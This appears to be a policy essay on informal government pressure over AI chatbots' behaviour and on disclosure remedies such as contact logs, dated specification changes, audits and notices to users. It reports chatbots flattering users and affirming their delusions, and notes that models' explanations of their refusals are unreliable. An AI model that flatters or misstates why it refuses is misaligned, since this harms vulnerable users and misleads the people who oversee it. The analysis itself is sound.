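Whether a request is lawful is a separate question from whether it is a good way to govern. One argument for informal pressure is that voters can remove a senator or a president, but nobody elected the executives who would otherwise decide how a model discusses abortion or suicide. Officials also know things that companies don't. Volokh gives the example of a security official who asks a newspaper to delay a story because it would get intelligence sources killed, and the editors may be glad of the warning. An agency that has seen criminals use a model in an attack could help its developer in the same way.

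Informal requests are also quick. In July 2023, when Congress had no general AI law close to passing, the Biden administration got seven leading developers to promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and to report the models' limitations publicly. The European Union, by comparison, took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. More companies later joined the US commitments, which were easy to revise and which the companies meant to keep only until regulation covered the same issues.

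In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general of states and territories, from both parties, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited deaths and objected to chatbots that flattered users, encouraged their delusions or told them they weren't delusional. They asked for safety tests, outside audits and warnings to users who had seen harmful outputs, and said companies that did nothing might be breaking state law. This was a demand about model values because it concerned how readily a model agrees with people. Few users would object if a model stopped affirming the delusions of someone in a psychotic episode.

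One argument against informal pressure is that voters elect officials to make law by certain procedures, and informal pressure avoids them. Nobody votes on the request, the official gives no public reasons, and users have nowhere to appeal. The request may come from an unelected aide and may be for something the legislature has refused to pass, as when a senator's aides pressed Facebook over campaigns' use of voter data. Officials also have a personal interest in how chatbots describe them, which they don't have in, say, the safety of bridges. Companies also make decisions without votes or appeals, but a user who dislikes one company's model can switch to another, unless officials pressure all the companies at once.

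Government requests are only partly reversible. An official can quickly withdraw one, but the company may keep the changes it made in response, as the Court confirmed for platforms in *Murthy*. A refusal trained into a model lasts until someone has a reason to remove it, whereas a statute can include an expiry date.

Openness, the absence of a threat and neutrality between viewpoints are the obvious tests for separating acceptable pressure from the rest. Here is how they apply to three real cases and two invented ones:

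| Case | Open? | Free of threats? | Neutral between viewpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 voluntary commitments | The text, but not the talks | No stated threat, though regulation was possible | Mostly, though some conservatives object to the promise on bias |
| Attorneys general on delusional outputs | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Missouri's letters on ranking presidents | Yes | No | No |
| Agency privately warns of a dangerous jailbreak | No | Yes | Yes |
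| Aide privately complains about answers on the president | No | No stated threat | No |

Secrecy is a poor test of whether government pressure is acceptable. Bailey made his demand publicly, while the warning about the jailbreak has to stay secret until the developer has fixed the fault. But people can object only to pressure they know about, which is why Bailey's letters drew criticism and the aide's complaint would not.

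The absence of a threat isn't a sufficient test by itself either. The aide makes no threat, but the 40 attorneys general did. Their threat is easier to defend than Bailey's because a company whose product drives people to suicide may be breaking the law, and an attorney general could try to prove it in court. Bailey's complaint was that chatbots ranked the wrong president last, which no court could find. A threat to enforce the law is legitimate when the official could plausibly win the case and wants only what winning would bring.

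Neutrality separates these five cases best, but officials can also claim it falsely more easily than the other two. Trump's order on "woke AI" demands neutrality but lists only ideas that the right dislikes. Even the attorneys general's demand that models not encourage delusions could become partisan, if officials began treating the belief that an election was stolen, or that it wasn't, as a delusion. One check is whether the official would make the same request if the answer favoured the other side. Outsiders can apply that check only to requests they know about, and an official who complains about a model's opinion of the president can't justify secrecy, as the agency could, by saying that publicity would help criminals.

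## Disclosing who shaped a model's behaviour

As of late 2026, if a White House aide complained to a developer about its chatbot's answers on the president, outsiders would probably find no trace of the complaint in the developer's published account of how the model should behave, its reports on government requests, or the government's own records.

### What developers publish about their models

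McMullan and Frazier (2026) write in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that only OpenAI and Anthropic publish a separate statement of values and use it in training. A reader could piece together something similar from Google's app guidelines and other documents. Meta has an acceptable use policy, and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts.

When a company publishes a prompt, users can read the actual instructions rather than a description of them. Users could read the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt, but they couldn't tell from it who had added the line or why. A prompt also doesn't show how the company trained the model.

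OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes its behaviour specification. Anyone on the staff can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and people from several departments approve the final version. Legal, policy and global affairs staff, who are the most likely to hear from governments, take part. The company says changes usually come from public feedback, problems that staff notice, new capabilities and products, and changes to its policies on behaviour and safety. It doesn't list government requests, which may be rare. But if a request persuaded OpenAI to change a safety policy, the resulting change to the Spec would appear as a policy change, and readers wouldn't know that an official had asked for it.

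In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, should have "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It committed to "further transparency" when it adapts a model significantly, for example because of local laws, especially if this could affect human rights. Laws are only an example in that clause, so users could fairly expect OpenAI to also disclose significant changes it made at the informal request of officials. Other companies that build on its models don't have to follow the commitment.

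One goal in the same document could work against disclosure. OpenAI wants to maintain its "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". An official who threatens an investigation puts that licence at risk, so OpenAI could soften a model's answers about the official and still be pursuing a published goal. OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates the latest revision to 29 October 2026 and mentions clearer guidance on "five core values" and human oversight.

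*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors" as authors. It also acknowledges "external reviewers" without naming them. Nothing suggests that these reviewers included officials, but a reader can't rule it out from the acknowledgement. The constitution explains at length why Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, for example, but the reason for a rule may be quite different from the reason a company added or changed it on a particular date.

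### What companies count in their transparency reports

Technology companies publish periodic transparency reports on the government requests they receive and how they respond. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI report how often governments asked for users' prompts and the model's replies, how often the company complied, and how many accounts were affected. Such requests can be very intrusive. Abdalla describes an American case in which investigators asked who had entered particular prompts into ChatGPT. But the companies' figures would not include a request to train a model to be gentler about a minister.

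OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. Under this policy, OpenAI considers the effect on human rights and may tell the user about the request unless the law forbids it. The policy explains how OpenAI would decide, but it doesn't list what governments have asked for.

Google, Meta and X publish some information about government requests to remove content. The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta count requests that cite Meta's rules separately from requests that cite national law. AI companies would need the same distinction. An official who complains that a chatbot has broken its developer's promise of neutrality is relying on a company rule, and the developer might not consider the complaint a legal request.

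Demands for user data are easy to count because they usually arrive as formal documents about particular accounts. An official's remark at a meeting is harder to recognise as a request. Counting it would also conceal its importance, because a request about one account and a remark that may change the answers hundreds of millions of people receive would each count as one.

### The Oversight Board's requests to 16 agencies

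Because the companies' reports contained so little, the Board asked the 16 government agencies whether they had sought users' prompts or models' replies, and whether they had asked companies to change the information a model gives or the opinions it promotes. It also asked for the legal basis of any such contact, and for data and examples, which no agency supplied.

| Answer | Agencies |
|---|---|
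| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil; Germany's Federal Network Agency; India's ministries of electronics and IT, home affairs, and information and broadcasting; Britain's Home Office and its communications regulator, Ofcom |
| No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Exempt as commercially confidential, and again on appeal | India's Election Commission |
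| Too expensive to answer; no reply to a narrower request | Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No formal response | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

An agency whose officials had phoned a developer but kept no note could truthfully say that it held no information. Staff might also have filed the record of a meeting about chatbots under "elections" and missed it in their search. The lack of a policy is even weaker evidence that no pressure occurred, because officials can press a company without having a policy on how to do it. The third and fourth questions also covered only requests, so an official who had complained that a chatbot was unfair to the minister, but requested nothing, could honestly answer no.

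The Board asked only one agency in Germany and one in South Africa, and another part of either government could easily have made a request. In Brazil it asked the Supreme Federal Court, the federal police, the prosecutors, the data protection agency, the justice ministry and the president's communications office. Six denials from such different bodies are better evidence that formal requests are rare there, but not better evidence that informal ones are rare.

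The Board began with countries whose governments appeared in social media companies' reports on content and data requests. This was a sensible way to find governments that send formal requests, but those that prefer to talk to companies privately may not stand out in them.

On 8 December 2026 the British government began consulting on whether the Online Safety Act should cover AI chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *AI Chatbot Influence Requests May Leave No Public Record, Board Member Says* (2026). Ofcom enforces the Act, so it may soon have more to disclose.

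### A log of official contacts

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage from a model's training to its use, and to publish policies on demands that conflict with human rights law. No company has to comply, because the Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta and made none here, as The Next Web notes in *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

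A company could follow this advice by keeping a log of every contact with an official about how its model behaves. In their Knight Institute essay, Harbath and Perault suggest that companies give recognised officials a portal for requests and publish the totals. A portal would miss the aide who complains at a meeting, so staff would have to record conversations too. A useful entry for that invented complaint might look like this:

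| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contact | 12 March, meeting in Washington between a White House aide and the company's policy chief |
| What the official said | The chatbot is "hard on the president"; the aide gave three examples and asked for no specific change |
| Law or consequence mentioned | None |
| Other business with the government | Officials are reviewing the company's next model before its release |
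| What the company checked | The three examples; staff found no factual errors |
| Decision | On 2 April the heads of policy and post-training told raters to prefer answers that "avoid needless controversy" |
| Reason recorded at the time | Users had also called the model preachy; one researcher objected that the rule would favour whoever is in office |
| Model affected | The version released on 20 May |
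| Measured effect | On 2,000 questions about the president, refusals rose from 6% to 14%; on 2,000 about other leaders, from 6% to 8% |
| Would the company have made the change anyway? | Yes, according to the policy chief, but probably later |

A conventional transparency report would count this conversation as one request, or leave it out because the aide asked for nothing. The log entry links the conversation to a decision, and the decision to a particular version of the model. It also records the pending review, which would make a mild remark from the White House harder to ignore. Readers can use the test results to judge the company's explanation. Refusals rose by eight points for the president and two for other leaders, so a rule that sounded general mostly protected the president.

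A log of government contacts would include letters, calls and meetings if staff knew they had to record them. It would omit a dinner conversation between an official and the chief executive unless the chief executive chose to report it. Speeches addressed to the whole industry might not count as contacts, though anyone can read them.

### Dated changes with reasons

OpenAI already publishes part of what this remedy requires. Its *Model Release Notes* date several revisions of the Spec and summarise what changed. In October 2025, for instance, the company extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The attorneys general's letter about delusional outputs came in December, so it can't have caused that revision, although earlier complaints might have.

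On 18 December, the same month as the letter, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, explaining that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and more support in a crisis. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out that an attorney general asked for the new section. OpenAI was vaguer about the February 2025 revision, which gave more weight to intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed that revision to the company's own research and "external feedback", which could have come from users, academics or a senator.

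OpenAI has been much more exact about other changes. In February 2026 it published a dated account of changes to how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering. It said it had reduced thinking time at the standard setting because users preferred faster replies, and had reduced it at another setting by accident and since restored it. An equally exact account of changes to political answers would be very informative.

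Even good notes on the Spec would miss changes made elsewhere. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the intended behaviour and not how the company trains for it. A developer could rewrite its instructions to raters without changing its specification. Apple's contractor said such rewrites happened more than 70 times in a year. The date of a new rule can also differ from the date when answers change, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

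A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong essay, argued that publishing a full specification is of little use unless the company promises to keep publishing it, because the company could otherwise later train its models on a secret specification without breaking any commitment. The commenter also wanted to see the specifications of models that companies use only internally. The same argument applies to models that developers supply only to governments, such as Claude Gov.

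The US government could probably require some of this disclosure. McMullan and Frazier think it can require companies to publish their specifications, because that is a factual disclosure, but cannot make them call a model "unbiased" or "patriotic". A duty to give reasons for a change to the specification is harder to classify. The date and wording of the change are facts, but a company could argue that an account of its motives is its own speech. A company that published a false reason might be deceiving its customers under the FTC's theory.

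### Notices to users

The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy, a government request or informal pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. This has a precedent on social media, where Meta, following the Board's advice, began in 2024 to tell people when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

Notices to users work best when a company uses a filter. If a separate program blocks an answer in one country, the company knows which rule triggered the block and can tell a user in Istanbul that it doesn't answer this question in Turkey because of the law on insulting the president. Changes made through training are much harder to disclose this way. When a model describes a minister mildly, even its developer may not know whether its answer would have been harsher without that training. The company could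 publish a general list of subjects on which it has adjusted the model to suit a government, but a company that complied quietly is unlikely to publish one.

The company should also write the notices itself rather than have the model generate them, since models' explanations for refusing are unreliable. A false notice would be worse than none, because users would believe it.

### Duties on officials

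Officials could keep records too. Harbath and Perault propose a presidential order that would require officials to submit requests to remove content in writing through a formal channel. The order might also require a yearly report to Congress on contacts with companies. They want companies to have a formal way to report improper pressure, much as FTC employees must already disclose private attempts by outsiders to influence a proceeding. The JAWBONE Act would create a public portal for officials' communications.

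Such duties would make the answer "no information held" more informative. If officials had to record every call to a developer about its model's answers, an agency with no record either made no calls or broke the rule. The two sides' records could also be compared, and someone would have to explain a meeting that appeared in the company's log but not in the agency's. But a presidential order would not cover senators, state attorneys general or foreign governments, because it binds only the executive branch.

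Besides disclosure, Harbath and Perault want to separate the officials who talk to companies about security or public health from those who regulate those companies. This would make a helpful call less threatening, but it wouldn't remove the threat altogether, because the company knows that both groups work for the same president.

### Audits and whistleblowers

An independent auditor could read what companies don't publish, including rater instructions, filter lists, test targets and the unedited log. The auditor would then catch a developer that changed its rater instructions but left the public specification alone. They could compare the old and new instructions and ask for the messages that led to each edit. But if the only record is the phrase "avoid needless controversy", the auditor won't know whose complaints the person who wrote it feared.

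Testing whether a model follows its specification doesn't answer this question either, because a model could score 100% on a specification that a minister had dictated. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI released to measure how well models follow its specification, and the company has published the results for successive models. Such tests can reveal a gap between what a developer promised and what it trained.

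Employees sometimes know about government pressure that nobody wrote down. A policy manager who heard a government aide's complaint, or an engineer told to drop a test about the president, could reveal that the company's published log is false. The instructions to Weibo's censors became public because a former employee leaked them. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company that softens its model to please an official has often broken no law. To protect these employees, a law would have to cover reports that a company's published log or reasons are false. It would still miss cases in which the employees agreed with the official or knew only the final wording of the rule.

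### Secrecy, candour and more pressure

Some contacts, such as a warning about a jailbreak, need to stay secret for a time. Courts may also allow broader secrecy. McMullan and Frazier cite a 2023 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld a restriction on what Twitter could disclose about government requests concerning its users.

A company could delay such entries and show the full text to an auditor in the meantime. Officials might call any awkward contact a security matter. The Metropolitan Police cited national security and the prevention of crime, among other reasons, in its reply to the Board. An auditor is therefore better placed than the official who made the request to decide what stays secret.

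Harbath and Perault value the candour of private talks, and losing it would be a real drawback, but a log doesn't have to record everything that was said. The sample entry contains the complaint and the decision and leaves out most of the conversation.

Harbath and Perault distinguish between educating a company and influencing it, which suggests that a log of contacts with officials could leave out purely factual briefings. Officials could abuse that exception by presenting a complaint as a briefing, so the company should record any meeting that leads to a change in the model. Harbath and Perault also recall that employees can find even "mere" persuasion hard to refuse, which is a good reason to record it.

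Disclosure may also attract more pressure. McMullan and Frazier expect politicians to target specifications because a staff member can mark up plain English without a technical expert, and because an amendment on patriotism or child safety is easy to show to voters. Similarly, some officials might send demands in order to appear in a log of government demands, and its record of concessions would show other governments which companies give in.

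A company would take the greatest risk if it were the only one to disclose all this. If the law required every large developer to keep a log, no company would stand out for having one, and staff could politely discourage an aide from complaining by explaining that they had to record it. Publishing entries only after a few months would make them less useful to officials who want headlines, who can already get them by writing an open letter.

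### When no official made contact

A developer that softens its model before any official complains can truthfully report that it received no complaints, so counts of complaints could be badly misleading. Suppose one developer receives 40 complaints in a year about its model's answers on the president and changes nothing, while another receives none because it has already trained its model to avoid the subject. A reader comparing the two totals would probably think the first developer was under more government influence, although only the second had changed its model.

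In this case, it would be more useful for the developer to publish a reason for every significant change, whoever suggested it, provided that researchers could also test the versions before and after. They could then check the stated reason against the model's behaviour. If the developer writes that it made the model less negative about politicians because users found it preachy, the new version should be gentler about senators, opposition leaders and foreign presidents as well as the president. If only the answers about the president have changed, the explanation is false or incomplete. Someone at the company also has to write the reason, and an auditor or a colleague may later find messages that contradict it.

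The comparison requires each model name to keep referring to the same model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" gives developers the latest model in ChatGPT. The company replaced the model behind that name on 24 November 2026 and plans to keep updating it. Researchers who tested "chat-latest" on 23 and 25 November would have tested two different models. If they hadn't read the changelog, they might have attributed any difference in behaviour to something an official said that week.

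Companies also retire old versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it left them available to developers at the time. Requiring companies to keep dated versions available to researchers for, say, two years would take some computing power, but it would let outsiders check an explanation long after the company gave it.

This approach also has gaps. A developer's first model has no earlier version to compare it with. A company may leave a fault uncorrected because fixing it would annoy officials, and then there is no change to explain. And if a developer makes its model gentler about every politician because it fears one of them, its stated reason will still pass the test.
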